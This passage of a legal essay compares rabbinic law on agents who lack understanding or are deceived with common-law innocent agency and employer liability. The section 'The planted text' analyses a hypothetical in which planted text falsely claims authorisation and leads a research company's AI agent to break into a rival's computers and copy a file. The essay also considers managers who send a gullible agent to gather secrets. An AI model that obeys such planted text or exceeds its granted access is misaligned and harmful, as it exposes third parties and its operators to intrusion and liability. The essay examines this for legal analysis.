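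Two scholars in third-century Palestine, Resh Lakish and Rabbi Yohanan, disagreed about how far this exemption goes, according to Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Kamma Daf 59b*. Resh Lakish, quoting his teacher Hezekiah, limited it to a sender who hands over a glowing coal, which the child then fans into a flame. In his view, a sender who hands over something already burning must pay, because his own act caused the damage. Rabbi Yohanan exempted the sender even then, because the "tongs of the deaf-mute" did the harm. He held the sender liable only if he also supplied the fuel. Hadran's *Bava Kamma 60* gives the full list of what the sender must have supplied as branches, thin wood and a light.

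This reflects a larger disagreement about why anyone must pay for a fire that spreads. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Setting a Fire Loose; Fanning a Fire Together with the Wind (59b-60a)* sets out the two theories. Resh Lakish compared a fire to an ox, which is property its owner must guard. Rabbi Yohanan compared it to an arrow, so the damage where it lands is still the act of the person who shot it. The Mekhilta, an early rabbinic commentary on Exodus, leans towards Rabbi Yohanan's view. In the passage translated in COJS's *Mekhilta of Rabbi Ishmael, Nezeqin 14*, the rabbis distinguish harm done by what a person owns from harm done "by himself", and they put fire in the second category.

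The theory of the ox explains why Resh Lakish made the sender pay for a flame, but it makes the exemption for a coal harder to understand. OU Torah's *Bava Kamma*, summarising the Talmud's objection, notes that a man who leaves his ox with a child pays for the damage. Rashi gave two explanations for the exemption. On one page he wrote that a coal cools when left alone, and the owner had no reason to expect the child to fan it. On this reading, the coal's owner was less careless than the owner of an unguarded ox. On another page he wrote that an ox is dangerous from the start, whereas the child made the coal dangerous. The duty to guard one's property then covers only things that are already dangerous.

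Rabbi Yohanan's exemption for a flame has attracted three explanations, which Yeshivat Har Etzion sorts out:

- Some of the Tosafists thought that a child looks after a flame to some extent, so that giving him one is less negligent than giving him an ox.
- Rashi in one place applied the theory of the arrow strictly. The fire that reached the crop was the deaf-mute's arrow and not the sender's.
- Rashi elsewhere compared what happens after the handover. An ox wanders off and does its damage without the deaf-mute, but somebody has to carry a flame to the haystack.

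According to Yeshivat Har Etzion, the phrase about the deaf-mute's tongs fits either of Rashi's accounts better than it fits the point about negligence. In the account that compares the flame with the ox, a person without understanding is still an actor in the events rather than someone else's instrument, and the damage can be attributed to him even though no court will make him pay for it.

The law on wind gives some support to this reading. Someone who lights a fire on his own land must keep it well back from the boundary. If he does not, and the fire crosses into the next field, he pays in full, even if it needed a breeze to get there. So a foreseeable natural force does not release him. A child wandering about with a burning stick is about as predictable as a breeze, yet Rabbi Yohanan released the person who gave the child the stick. Foreseeability alone cannot explain that ruling. He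 must have thought that a human being, even one without understanding, separates the sender from the harm in a way that wind does not.

The same mishnah also holds the last person to act liable. If one person brings fire and another then brings wood, the one who brought the wood pays. If the wood came first, the one who brought the fire pays. If a third person then fans the flame, he pays. This rule also helps explain why Rabbi Yohanan requires the sender to supply fuel, since a sender who provides the flame, kindling and branches leaves nothing for the child to add.

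Maimonides sided with Resh Lakish. In his *Damages to Property*, the sender of a coal is exempt in a human court because a coal usually goes out before it can set anything alight, while the sender of a flame pays, "for his deeds caused the damage". Holding the sender of a flame liable makes good sense, because a householder who gives a small boy a lit torch has created a danger that can cause damage without a further mistake from anyone. Calling the boy's walk across the field an intervening act seems strained. The same chapter exempts a sender who gives the fire to a competent adult, without distinguishing between a coal and a flame.

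The Posen Library's *Mishnah Bava Kamma* suggests that heavenly liability exists for people who cause an injury but escape liability in court on a technicality, such as the lack of a direct causal link. This explanation fits the case of the coal, where the sender was careless but escaped the court because of the carrier he happened to choose.

### Sheep and Temple money

The result is the opposite for sheep. *Hakoneis* (Yanofsky, 2023) sets out the Mishnah's rules. An owner who pens his flock and closes the gate properly is not liable if the animals get out. He is liable if he leaves them in the hot sun, where they grow agitated and break loose, or if he entrusts them to a deaf-mute, a mentally incompetent person or a minor. If he gives them to a shepherd, the shepherd takes over his responsibility. The Mekhilta also holds an owner liable when he sends his sheep out to graze with someone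 who lacks understanding.

The owner in these rulings is liable for failing in his own duty to guard the flock, not for anything the child did. Putting a child in charge did not fulfil that duty, just as a broken gate would not have. The child's incompetence makes the owner liable here, but in the case of the coal it leaves the victim with nobody to sue. Rashi's comparison of the ox with the flame explains the difference, since sheep go off and eat the neighbour's crop by themselves. The comparison applies less well to dangerous property that someone has to carry to the place where it does harm.

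The sender is also liable in a ruling about Temple money, and here he did give an errand. Mishnah Meilah 6:2, translated in Hadran's *Meilah 21*, concerns a householder who sends a coin to a shop with a deaf-mute, a mentally incompetent person or a minor, without realising that the coin belongs to the Temple. The householder is liable for misusing consecrated property if the messenger buys what he asked for. If the messenger buys something else, the shopkeeper is liable instead, once he spends the coin. The messenger is not liable in either case.

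The scholars of the Talmud objected that such people cannot be agents. Rabbi Elazar answered with a comparison from the laws of purity. Olives become susceptible to ritual impurity only after moisture has wetted them in a way their owner wants. Moisture that collects in a vat softens the olives for pressing, so the law treats the owner as if he had intended it. Moisture in a basket drains away without helping him, so it does not make the olives susceptible. The vat has no intentions and nobody appointed it as an agent, but the result suits the owner, as does the child's purchase. Rabbi Yohanan compared the child to a monkey that carries food to the place where its owner wants it.

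Under both answers, the agent need not be competent, and the test is whether the sender got what he asked for. Obadiah of Bartenura, whose fifteenth-century commentary accompanies *Mishnayos Meilah Perek 6 Mishnah 2*, likewise reasons that these people are not capable of agency but the errand got done. The sender's unspoken wishes do not count. If he told a messenger to fetch money from the window and the messenger did so, he cannot defend himself by saying he meant a different window.

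Instructions also limit the sender's liability. Sefaria's summary of the chapter gives the example of a host who tells a competent agent to serve each guest one piece of meat, not knowing that the meat is consecrated. The agent offers two pieces, and the guests take a third piece themselves. The host is liable for the first piece, the agent for the second and the guests for the third. A child agent cannot be liable, so his share passes to the next in line, the shopkeeper.

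This mishnah proves that a principal can be liable through a person who is incapable of agency, if there is a legal reason to consider the outcome instead of the agent. It would be rash to draw a broader rule from it, because misuse of Temple property is one of the three wrongs for which Scripture allows agency anyway. The offering is also due only for unwitting misuse, so the householder did not knowingly ask anyone to do wrong, and he owes the offering for his own lapse.

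### Why the sender of the coal does not pay

If Ravina's test is right, the sender of the coal should pay. Medieval and later commentators have given four explanations for why he does not.

The Tosafists' explanation is the simplest. People without understanding cannot be agents, so Ravina's test, which decides whether an agent's wrong counts as the sender's, does not apply. The sender has only caused the harm indirectly, and a court orders no payment for that. The scholars' objection in the discussion of Temple money starts from the same premise, which is strong evidence for the Tosafists' explanation.

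But this account makes the yard hard to explain, because a yard has less understanding than any child and Ravina still called it an agent. The Tosafists can reply that Scripture expressly includes the yard but not children, though that gives no reason for the difference. Their account also has the ugly consequence that a man who hands a child a coal and tells him to burn down the neighbour's barn is no more liable as a principal than a man who hands it over without thinking.

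Yom Tov of Seville, the thirteenth- and fourteenth-century commentator known as the Ritva, avoided that consequence. Yeshivat Har Etzion quotes his explanation that the sender in the Mishnah "did not tell them to cause damage". He merely gave the child the burning object, in such a way that it could do harm only through the child's handling. The sender is therefore exempt because he gave no wrongful instruction, not because the child lacks capacity. If he had told the child to set fire to the neighbour's property, he would presumably have to pay in a human court.

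This is the most attractive of the four accounts on grounds of justice, but it is a strained reading of the Mishnah. The scholars in Kiddushin explained the ruling on the competent adult by the rule against agency for wrongdoing, so they must have imagined a sender who told the adult to burn something. Yeshivat Har Etzion points out that, on the Ritva's account, the sender gives an order in the half of the ruling about the adult but not in the other half, although the wording is the same. Abraham adds that if liability depended on the instruction, the Mishnah should have compared a child who received one with a child who did not, rather than a child with an adult.

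The *Nimukei Yosef*, a commentary by the fifteenth-century Spanish scholar Joseph Haviva, distinguishes younger minors from older ones. According to Haviva, a child too young to tell a pebble from a nut is like a yard, and his sender is liable, because nobody can say of the child, in the words of Rav Sama's test, that he does the errand if he wants and leaves it if he does not. Such a child has neither obligation nor choice. An older child, who has no obligation but does make choices, resembles the Israelite in the priest's case, and Ravina and Rav Sama would presumably disagree about him.

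Haviva's suggestion has the merit of treating understanding as a matter of degree. Its weakness, which Shabbatai HaKohen pointed out, is that a yard makes its owner liable by being his agent, and a minor cannot be an agent, so it is hard to see how a minor can be like a yard.

Lorberbaum, as Abraham explains, answered HaKohen by dividing agency into two kinds. The ordinary kind comes from the law about the priests' share of the crop, where the rabbis read the words "you, even you" as requiring an agent who resembles the principal, which excludes minors and non-Jews. Such an agent exercises a power on the principal's behalf, such as making a divorce take effect or turning ordinary grain into the priests' share. Agency for wrongs comes from the verses about Temple property, misappropriated deposits and stolen animals, which attribute an act and its punishment to the sender as if he had done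 it himself. These verses do not contain the words "you, even you", so in Lorberbaum's view a minor or a non-Jew can make the sender liable under them.

The distinction is a good one. A power should be transferred only to someone fit to hold it, and it would be dangerous to let a child divorce other people's wives. But a man can be blamed for a slaughter he arranged even if the slaughterer was unfit to hold any power. Lorberbaum's account also fits the mishnah about Temple money very well, because there a child does make the sender liable. The scholars' objection in that passage is harder for him to explain, because if the exclusion of minors never applied to this kind of wrong, it is unclear why anyone was surprised. He could reply that they reached his conclusion through the comparison with the olive vat.

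The sender of the coal still does not have to pay, because arson is not among the wrongs for which Scripture establishes agency, and the sender in the Mishnah may not have ordered anyone to burn anything. Even so, Abraham groups Lorberbaum with the Ritva and Haviva, because all three accept that a person without understanding can in principle be an agent for a wrong, which the Tosafists deny. If a man orders a child to burn a barn and gives the child only a coal, the Ritva would give the barn's owner a claim in court, while the Tosafists would leave the owner only a claim before Heaven.

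### Who counts as lacking understanding

The three stock examples have little in common apart from their legal treatment. A minor grows out of the category. The rabbis judged mental incompetence by conduct, and Sefaria's *Disability in Jewish Texts* lists the signs they used: going out alone at night, sleeping in a cemetery and tearing one's clothes. Rav Huna required all three signs at once, while Rabbi Yohanan thought one was enough.

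Modern authorities have revised the category of the deaf-mute. In the ancient world, a person who could neither hear nor speak often had no way to learn what the law required. A translator's note in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Rosh Hashanah.3.10* gives this as the reason for the old classification and concludes that someone trained in sign language is no longer legally a deaf-mute. The Conservative movement's law committee reached a similar conclusion in 2011, when it adopted a responsum by Rabbi Pamela Barmash on the status of deaf people who sign. If a deaf adult who signs burns a field at someone else's request, he is therefore a competent agent and must pay for the damage himself.

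An agent who lacks capacity cannot be made to pay, but liability does not always return to the sender. The victim needs a separate ground for a claim against the sender, such as attribution, a failure to guard dangerous property, or the sender's own act that caused the harm. In the table, "child" stands for any agent without understanding.

| Agent | Test or ground | Who pays or bears the penalty |
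|---|---|---|
| Competent adult told to burn a field | Subject to the obligation and able to refuse | The agent alone |
| Married woman or slave told to steal | Subject to the obligation, though without money | The agent, on acquiring property |
| Yard that holds a stolen animal | No obligation and no choice | The owner of the yard |
| Israelite who betroths a divorcée for a priest | Able to refuse, but not subject to the obligation | Ravina and Isserles: the priest. Rav Sama: nobody |
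| Woman who cuts a boy's hair for a man | Able to refuse, but not subject to the obligation | Ravina and Isserles: the man. Rav Sama: nobody |
| Child given a coal | Indirect causation | Nobody in a human court; the sender by the laws of Heaven |
| Child given a flame | Whether the sender or the carrier caused the fire | Resh Lakish and Maimonides: the sender. Rabbi Yohanan: the sender, by the laws of Heaven only |
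| Child given a flame and fuel | The sender's own act | The sender |
| Child given a coal and told to burn a field | Whether such a person can be an agent for a wrong | Tosafists: the sender, by the laws of Heaven only. Ritva: the sender, in a human court |
| Child left in charge of sheep | Failure to guard | The owner of the sheep |
| Child who spends Temple money as told | The errand got done | The sender |
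| Child who spends Temple money on something else | The errand did not get done | The shopkeeper, on spending the coin |

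## Agents who do not know they are doing wrong

A man sends a messenger to fetch an ox from a neighbour's house, claiming to own the ox. It actually belongs to the neighbour, and the man is stealing it. The messenger is a competent adult who is bound by the law against theft and could have refused the errand, so under both Ravina's test and Rav Sama's he should answer alone. But under the argument about master and student, an agent is to blame because he obeyed a human being's command over God's, and this messenger did not know that the two conflicted.

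It matters whose act removed the ox, because once a thief lifts an animal or takes it off the owner's land, he bears the loss even if it dies by accident. Mordechai ben Hillel, a thirteenth-century German authority, held that the sender had taken the ox through the messenger. A medieval gloss on Maimonides' code, summarised in Dafyomi Advancement Forum's *THE REASON WHY EIN SHALI'ACH L'DEVAR AVEIRAH*, likens the messenger to a yard, which has no control over what people put in it. The messenger could have stayed at home, but Yehuda Froman (2021), in *אין שליח לדבר עבירה*, explains that this freedom was an illusion, because the facts as he saw them gave him no reason to refuse.

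### The dispute over the unknowing agent

The ruling grew out of a mishnah about a thief who uses someone else's animal to pay a debt, or gives it to a priest to redeem his firstborn son. There is no liability if the animal dies while the recipient is still dragging it across the owner's land, but there is if the recipient has already lifted it or taken it off the land. The wording is ambiguous about who is liable. Rashi preferred the reading that it is the thief, who had told the recipient to go and take the animal.

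The Tosafists accepted this reading and asked how it fits the rule that there is no agency for wrongdoing (Bava Kamma 79a). They answered that the recipient thought the animal was the thief's and saw nothing wrong in taking it, so the sender knew he would take it. On their account, a sender is usually exempt because he does not know whether his agent will go through with the sin, and a sender who has lied to his agent has removed that uncertainty.

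The Tosafists had to defend the same view against a passage in Kiddushin 42b, where the scholars were surprised that a householder owes an offering when his agent spends Temple money. The offering is due only for unwitting misuse, which suggests that the agent did not know the money was sacred. But if a sender is always liable for an unknowing agent, the scholars had no reason to be surprised. The Tosafists replied that the agent must have realised on the way that the money was sacred. The Ritva thought the agent knew nothing. Since the scholars still expected the rule to exempt the sender, he concluded that the rule must cover unknowing agents. In his view, the argument about master and student describes most cases, but the rule itself comes from Scripture and applies even where the argument does not.

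The Ritva's reading is easier, since the passage doesn't mention an agent who remembers halfway to the shop. *אין שליח לדבר עברה* (2021), another Hebrew study of the rule, sets out his second argument. Even if the argument about master and student does set the limits of the rule, the agent's appointment may be void because he accepted the errand by mistake and would have refused had he known the truth. In that case, he never represented the sender. The study suggests the Tosafists could reply that the agent would now be very glad to have been an agent, since otherwise he might be liable himself.

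Froman traces the disagreement to how the rule fits into the law. If it is an exception to the maxim that a person's agent is as himself, then the maxim applies again wherever the reason for the exception does not. The Ritva seems to have treated it as a separate rule of criminal responsibility, under which someone who proposes an offence is not responsible for it if another person actually commits it. That can hold even when the other person is an adult who does not know he is doing wrong. Froman also addresses a difficulty for the Tosafists, since most authorities do not let the supposed reason for a verse limit its application. He answers with Mordechai's statement, made in another context, that a surprising law needs a reason. A rule that suspends agency only for sins is surprising, so its reason can fairly affect how it applies.

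Joseph Haviva agreed with the Ritva and offered two further proofs. First, a yard does not know that the animal inside it is stolen, so if an agent's ignorance were enough to make the sender liable, the scholars should not have been puzzled that a thief is liable through his yard. Second, Shammai cited the story of King David and Uriah to show that a person who orders a killing is liable, although Joab, who carried out the order, supposed that Uriah deserved to die. If an unknowing agent always made the sender liable, the story would prove nothing about agents who know they are doing wrong.

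Solomon Luria, who taught in sixteenth-century Poland, answered that the puzzle about the yard belonged to an early stage of the discussion, and that the scholars eventually held the owner liable because nobody can tell a yard to obey God. AllDaf's *SHALI'ACH L'DEVAR AVEIRAH B'SHOGEG* reports Luria's view that Joab must have known. David had told him to arrange the death discreetly, which is not how a king executes a criminal. The biblical story partly supports Luria. Joab told his messenger to say that Uriah was dead too if the king grew angry about the casualties, which shows that Joab understood what David wanted. But he could have understood it and still thought David had good grounds, which is how Shabbatai HaKohen read the story.

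HaKohen gave the fullest case against the Tosafists in his commentary on Choshen Mishpat 348. He argued that Ravina used "not subject to the obligation" for an agent to whom the prohibition never applies, whereas a man excused because he was misinformed is still bound by the law of theft. An ignorant agent also still has the choice that mattered to Rav Sama. HaKohen added that the argument about master and student may apply after all, because nobody is compelled to run an errand and the agent should have made sure that it involved no wrong. Some two centuries later, Meir Simchah of Dvinsk argued similarly about an agent who handles meat from a burnt offering. According to Dafyomi Advancement Forum's *WHEN DO WE SAY EIN SHALI'ACH L'DEVAR AVEIRAH?*, he held that the agent has his own duty to be alert to the prohibition, and that his carelessness cancels the agency.

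A duty to check is reasonable when there are warning signs, for instance if the sender asks the messenger to collect the ox at night through a hole in the fence. It is much harder to accept for every errand, because employees and couriers could do very little if they had to verify every instruction before acting on it. Even when the messenger should have asked questions, his failure to do so is a poor reason to excuse the sender who lied to him.

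Maimonides appears to agree with HaKohen. Siegel, in *Shelichut le-Dvar Aveira and the Heter Mekhira*, points out that Maimonides described the misuse of Temple property as an exception to the rule. The offering is due only for unwitting misuse, so such misuse can be an exception only if the rule normally covers unknowing agents. Ezekiel Landau, the chief rabbi of Prague in the later eighteenth century, drew the same conclusion and added an argument from procedure. A court could execute only someone whom witnesses had warned, and a warning to the sender of a killer would be uncertain if the killer knew that murder is wrong, because he might still back out. Landau inferred that Shammai and his opponents must have had an unknowing killer in mind when they disputed the sender's liability, and the majority exempted the sender. His argument is ingenious but fragile, because Shammai might have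 meant a killer so controlled by the sender that his obedience was certain, or a punishment short of execution.

Moses Isserles followed the Tosafists and inferred from the case of the ox that the rule protects the sender only if the agent is subject to the obligation and knows that he is doing wrong. In his gloss on Choshen Mishpat 348:8, a thief who has to leave town sends someone to bring him a stolen object from its hiding place. The carrier must pay because he knew it was stolen. According to AllDaf, Elijah, the Gaon of Vilna, inferred that a carrier who did not know is exempt and the sender pays.

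Joshua Falk used ignorance to explain one of the scriptural exceptions, the keeper who has someone else take the goods in his care. According to AllDaf's *SHALI'ACH L'DEVAR AVEIRAH FOR SHELICHUS YAD*, Falk held the keeper liable only if the agent did not know that the goods were another person's, was not subject to the obligation or had no money to pay. His contemporary Joel Sirkes objected that the Talmud treats this case as a real exception, which it would hardly be if it covered only agents whom the rule already excluded.

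The dispute leaves it unclear whether the ox's owner will be compensated. Isserles understood Haviva to mean that the messenger must pay for the ox. HaKohen replied that Haviva had only exempted the sender, and that a messenger who knew nothing should not be charged. If neither the sender nor the messenger pays, the owner bears the loss, and the thief profits from having chosen an honest messenger. The Tosafists' result is fairer, even though their reading of the Temple passage is weaker.

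### An agent known for such wrongs

If the sender's exemption depends on what he could expect, it should also disappear when he picks an agent who is sure to obey. Isserles accepted this in a gloss on Choshen Mishpat 388, drawing on Simeon Duran, a fifteenth-century authority in Algiers who had upheld agency for wrongdoing when the agent was an apostate. HaKohen rejected the gloss.

Modern summaries of the gloss disagree about what the agent must be known for. Yeshivat Har Etzion describes him as a known violator of Jewish law in general, while Siegel describes someone known to break the particular prohibition without qualms. Siegel's version fits the reasoning better, because a man who eats forbidden food every day is not especially likely to burn down a barn for a stranger. The person who asks him to can still claim to have expected a refusal.

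Aryeh Leib Heller, author of the commentary *Ketzot HaChoshen*, sided with HaKohen, who based the exemption on the verses. But Isserles may not have been relying on agency at all. *אין שליח לדבר עברה* mentions a suggestion in *Machaneh Ephraim* that the sender is liable under *garmi*, a form of causation close enough to the damage for a court to order payment. Isserles's other source, a responsum of Meir of Rothenburg, seems to support this explanation. On this account, the agent's sin remains his own, and the verses about agency don't exempt the sender, who pays because sending a practised offender is itself a way of doing damage.

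That would still not make people liable for everything a known offender does with their help. Israel Isserlein, a fifteenth-century Austrian authority, exempted a man who had shown a known thief a tunnel through which he could steal, because the man had caused the loss only indirectly. Isserles wondered why Isserlein needed that reason, when he could have said that there is no agency for wrongdoing. One answer, which the Dafyomi Advancement Forum reports from a later gloss, is that a known thief will surely use the tunnel, so the man could not plead that he expected the thief to obey God. Falk answered that showing someone an opportunity to steal is not the same as sending him to do it.

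### Innocent agency

English and American criminal lawyers classify the cases of the messenger and the ox as innocent agency. A person who brings about a criminal act through someone who is not guilty of the crime is treated as the offender if he has the state of mind the crime requires. The intermediary may be innocent because he is too young, is insane or has been deceived.

The standard English case is *R v Michael* (1840). Catherine Michael, who wanted her baby dead, gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse did not think the baby needed any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld Michael's conviction for murder, as if she had given the poison herself. She had not planned for the boy to give it, but his act brought about the death she intended, and he was too young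 to be responsible for it.

Section 2(b) of title 18 of the United States Code contains the principle in American federal law. It punishes as a principal anyone who wilfully causes an act to be done which would be a federal offence if he or another person did it directly. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant caused the act and had the intent required for the offence, but need not prove that the person who physically performed the act was guilty of anything. Congress added the words "or another" in 1951 to extend the section to people who could not commit the offence in person, such as an outsider who causes a bank officer to do something that is a crime only for bank officers.

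The Supreme Court applied the section in *Pereira v United States* (1954). Pereira had defrauded a wealthy widow of $35,000. He took her cheque, drawn on a bank in Los Angeles, to a bank in El Paso, whose staff sent it to California for payment. Transporting fraudulently obtained property across state lines was a federal crime. Nobody at the bank had reason to suspect a crime, and Pereira had not carried the cheque to California himself. The Court held that he had caused its transport, since everyone knows that banks send out-of-state cheques away for payment. The Tosafists reasoned similarly when they held the sender liable because an innocent person would predictably do as he wished.

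Maimonides reached a similar result for garments of wool and linen woven together, which Jewish law forbids wearing. If someone dresses another person in such a garment and the wearer does not know what it is made of, the one who dressed him is flogged, as Abraham notes. Putting a stumbling block before the blind does not carry a flogging, so Maimonides must have regarded the person who did the dressing as committing the offence itself. If the wearer knows, the wearer is flogged and the other person has only put a stumbling block before him. This is very close to innocent agency, but it does not settle the case of the ox, because the person who puts a garment on someone else acts with his own hands.

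Innocent agency becomes harder to apply when the intermediary is guilty of a lesser offence. If he is fully guilty, English lawyers call him the principal offender and the person behind him an accomplice. But suppose a man hands a friend a gun that he knows is loaded with real bullets, says they are blanks and asks the friend to frighten someone with it. The friend fires and kills. He may well be guilty of manslaughter for playing with a gun, but not of murder. In *R v Richards* (1974), the Court of Appeal held that a woman who hired men to injure her husband could not be convicted of a graver offence than they were, though she had intended worse injuries. Under that rule, the man who supplied the gun would escape a murder conviction. In *R v Howe* (1987), the House of Lords discussed the gun example, thought that result absurd and disapproved of *Richards*.

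The American Model Penal Code, a draft on which many states based their own codes, limits this form of liability to people who cause "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in the conduct. Section 2(b) has no such restriction, so a partly guilty intermediary is less of a problem for prosecutors in a federal case. Someone who induces a fully guilty intermediary is punishable as a principal anyway, under the neighbouring provision on aiding and abetting.

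### The planted text

In the deceived variant of the retailer's case, somebody plants a text claiming that the rival has authorised access to its computers, and the research company's agent believes it. Suppose first that the agent is a human researcher. American law punishes intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and the English statute requires the intruder to know that the access is unauthorised. The researcher thought she had permission, so on the usual reading she commits neither offence. The person who planted the text intended the entry and knew it was unauthorised. He is guilty of the intrusion he caused her to carry out, and section 2(b) fits his conduct well.

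If the researcher suspected that the text was false and deliberately avoided checking, American courts could treat her as if she had known it was false. She would then be guilty too, though whoever planted the text would remain liable. Carelessness alone would not make her guilty of an offence that requires intent, but she might still face a civil claim.

*Operational Agency* accepts that an AI system can carry out the physical part of a crime, such as entering a protected computer, but denies that it can have a guilty mind. On that view an AI agent is always innocent in the sense the doctrine requires, whether or not anyone has deceived it, so there is no need to ask what it suspected. The prosecutor still has to find a human with the necessary intent. In the variant where the retailer ordered the break-in, that could be whoever gave the order. In the variant where the agent was deceived,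 the retailer wanted a lawful forecast, the research company wanted to supply one, and the only criminal is the person who planted the text.

The Jewish sources are harder to apply because the thief in the case of the ox both gave the errand and told the lie, while here different people did those two things. The retailer gave an errand, but it told no lie and did not ask for the file. The Tosafists held the thief liable because he knew that his messenger would take the ox. Nobody at the retailer knew that an agent would enter the rival's system, so even Isserles would have no reason to call the retailer the sender of the break-in.

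The person who planted the text lied to the agent but did not appoint it. If he wrote only that access is permitted, he resembles the man who showed the thief the tunnel, except that he also deceived the agent. If he wrote an order to copy the file and send it to him, he is much more like the thief with the ox, and under the Tosafists' approach there is a good argument for attributing the break-in to him. But an agent normally accepts an errand from someone, and this agent believed it was still working for the research company. The comparison with the yard does not fully resolve this problem, because a yard acts for its owner and this man owns nothing in the case. In HaKohen's view, the rule would exempt him even if he counted as a sender. A court could then make him pay only if it judged his part in the damage direct enough.

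The retailer's position changes if it knew that its own agent believed almost anything it read, or passed work to other agents that did. This knowledge does not make the retailer a criminal, because section 2(b) requires wilfulness, and a company that hopes its agent will not be fooled does not intend the result. But the managers would intend the intrusion if they sent out a gullible agent because they expected it to pick up secrets that they could not ask for openly, even if their instruction looked lawful. David similarly intended Uriah's death, although he left the killing to the Ammonites.

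In a civil claim, a defendant often argues that a stranger's crime broke the link between his own carelessness and the harm. The Restatement (Second) of Torts rejects that argument where the likelihood of the stranger's act is what made the defendant careless. The research company gave an easily misled agent access to passwords and the open web, which created the opportunity for the person who planted the text. The rival could therefore sue the company for carelessness even if nobody ever identifies that person. The claim against the retailer is weaker unless the retailer knew, or should have found out, what sort of agent its own agent would hire.

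A record of past intrusions would help the rival in the same way. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), officers supervising young offenders on an island went to bed, and several of the boys took a yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owners a duty of care, although the boys had chosen to do the damage. Isserles's gloss on the habitual offender helps the rival less, because he was discussing people who send an agent to do wrong. If the retailer asks for a lawful forecast from an agent that has broken into computers before, the rival's better complaint is that the retailer should not have used that agent, or should have kept it away from other companies' passwords.

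## Respondeat superior: paying for a choice one did not make

To win a claim for carelessness against the research company, the rival has to prove that someone there took too little care. Under respondeat superior, a victim does not have to prove this. The employer must pay even if it hired a good worker, trained him well and forbade exactly what he did.

The wrongdoer must be an employee, though an unpaid volunteer can count as one if the principal has the right to direct his work. The employee must also have committed a tort himself. If a van driver taking every care hits a man who runs into the road, neither the driver nor his company is liable. The tort must also fall within the scope of employment, which in the American Law Institute's Restatement covers assigned work and any course of conduct subject to the employer's control. An act falls outside the scope if it belongs to an independent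 course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An employee who acts partly for the employer and partly for himself therefore stays within the scope.

In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB*, Lord Burrows (2023) distinguishes vicarious liability from strict liability, though lawyers often call it that. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product is liable for something he did himself, even if he took every care. A vicariously liable employer has committed no tort, but the law treats him as a joint wrongdoer with the employee, who owed the duty and broke it. The victim can sue either or both, though he recovers his loss only once. Di Trani's sender would have been only a guarantor, whereas a common-law victim can sue the employer without first pursuing the employee.

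Hart and Honoré's principle that a free and informed choice displaces earlier causes does not protect the employer, because the victim does not have to prove that the employer caused the harm.

### Frolics and detours

The classic statement of the limits comes from a case about a road accident. A servant driving his master's cart had gone out of his way and injured a man, and the master argued that he should not have to pay. In the passage quoted in Case Judgments' *Joel v Morison (1834)*, Baron Parke held that a master is liable if the servant strays from the route while driving on the master's business, even against implied commands, but not if the servant was "going on a frolic of his own".

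Disobedience therefore does not release the employer. If it did, employers could avoid liability for crashes by giving drivers a written order to drive carefully. A frolic, by contrast, is an activity separate from the job. In *Mitchell v Crassweller* (1853), a driver returned to his employers' shop at the end of the day and collected the stable key, but instead of putting the horse away, he drove a fellow worker across London. He hit two people on the way back. The employers were not liable, because the driver had finished their work and begun a journey of his own.

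The line between these cases is hard to draw. A courier who goes two streets out of his way for a sandwich is on a detour, and one who drives 60 miles to see a friend is on a frolic, but courts have disagreed about when a frolic ends and the courier is back at work. Older American law handled this with a list of factors: the kind of work the employee was hired for, the time and place, whether he meant at least partly to serve the employer, and, if he used force, whether the employer could have expected it. The D.C. Court of Appeals kept to that list in *Trump v. Carroll*, a 2023 ruling on how to decide whether a president's remarks about a woman who had accused him of sexual assault fell within his job.

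The 2006 Restatement dropped the tests of time and place and relies on purpose. Geistfeld (2024), in *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine*, agrees that place matters little now that people work from home at all hours, but he doubts that purpose is a clearer test. In a laboratory trial he cites, happier workers were about 10–12% more productive. On that evidence, the courier serves his employer by getting a sandwich that makes him happier, and perhaps by visiting his friend too.

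### The drunken sailor

Under the purpose test, an employer has an easy defence when an employee does something pointless. One night in the 1960s, a drunk Coast Guard seaman returned from shore leave to his ship, the *Tamaroa*, which was under repair in a floating drydock in Brooklyn. Judge Friendly relates that on his way aboard the seaman turned some wheels on the drydock wall, opening the valves that flooded its tanks. The ship slid off its blocks and fell against the wall. According to the trial judge, Weinstein, in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States*, the drydock's owner, Bushey, claimed $750,000 from the United States, and the government claimed twice as much from Bushey for the ship.

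Nobody ever found out why the seaman turned the wheels, and it would be absurd to say that he did it for the Coast Guard. In 1968 Judge Friendly and his colleagues on the federal appeals court in New York held the government liable anyway. Friendly thought a business could not fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents that are characteristic of its activities. The Coast Guard's arrangements required its crew to cross the drydock at all hours, and sailors sometimes come back drunk. It did not matter that nobody could have predicted exactly what this seaman would do.

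Friendly added that the government would not have been liable if the seaman had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, because a drunken sailor in a bar is no more dangerous than any other drunk.

California's courts had already moved in this direction. In *Carr v William C. Crowell Co.* (1946), a worker on a building site threw a hammer at a man after an argument. The employer pointed out that throwing the hammer did not serve its business. Justice Roger Traynor wrote, "Men do not discard their personal qualities when they go to work," and held the employer liable because the quarrel arose out of the work.

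Most American courts have declined to follow Friendly and Traynor, and Geistfeld explains why. The two judges were borrowing from workers' compensation, under which employers pay for workplace injuries as a cost of doing business, without proof of fault. If being a cost of the business were enough for liability, businesses would have to pay for every injury they cause, even when everybody has been careful, and tort law has never required that.

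Yet the purpose test has ugly results too. In a 2023 Utah case, a patient with chronic pain alleged that a physician's assistant had touched her sexually and threatened to withhold her medication if she refused him. The state's supreme court held that his employer was not vicariously liable, because he was not employed to do this kind of thing. Under the court's test, it did not matter that his power over her medication came entirely from his job.

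Geistfeld proposes that if a job makes a particular wrong more likely than it is in ordinary life, the employer should be liable for that wrong, whatever the employee's motive. This is close to Friendly's reasoning about the bar, and it gives the enterprise theory the limit that other judges found missing. The test would make the clinic liable for what the assistant did, but not for an assault he committed at a party. It is a better test than purpose for deliberate wrongs, though Geistfeld acknowledges that the purpose test still prevails in most states.

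### Deliberate wrongs in English law

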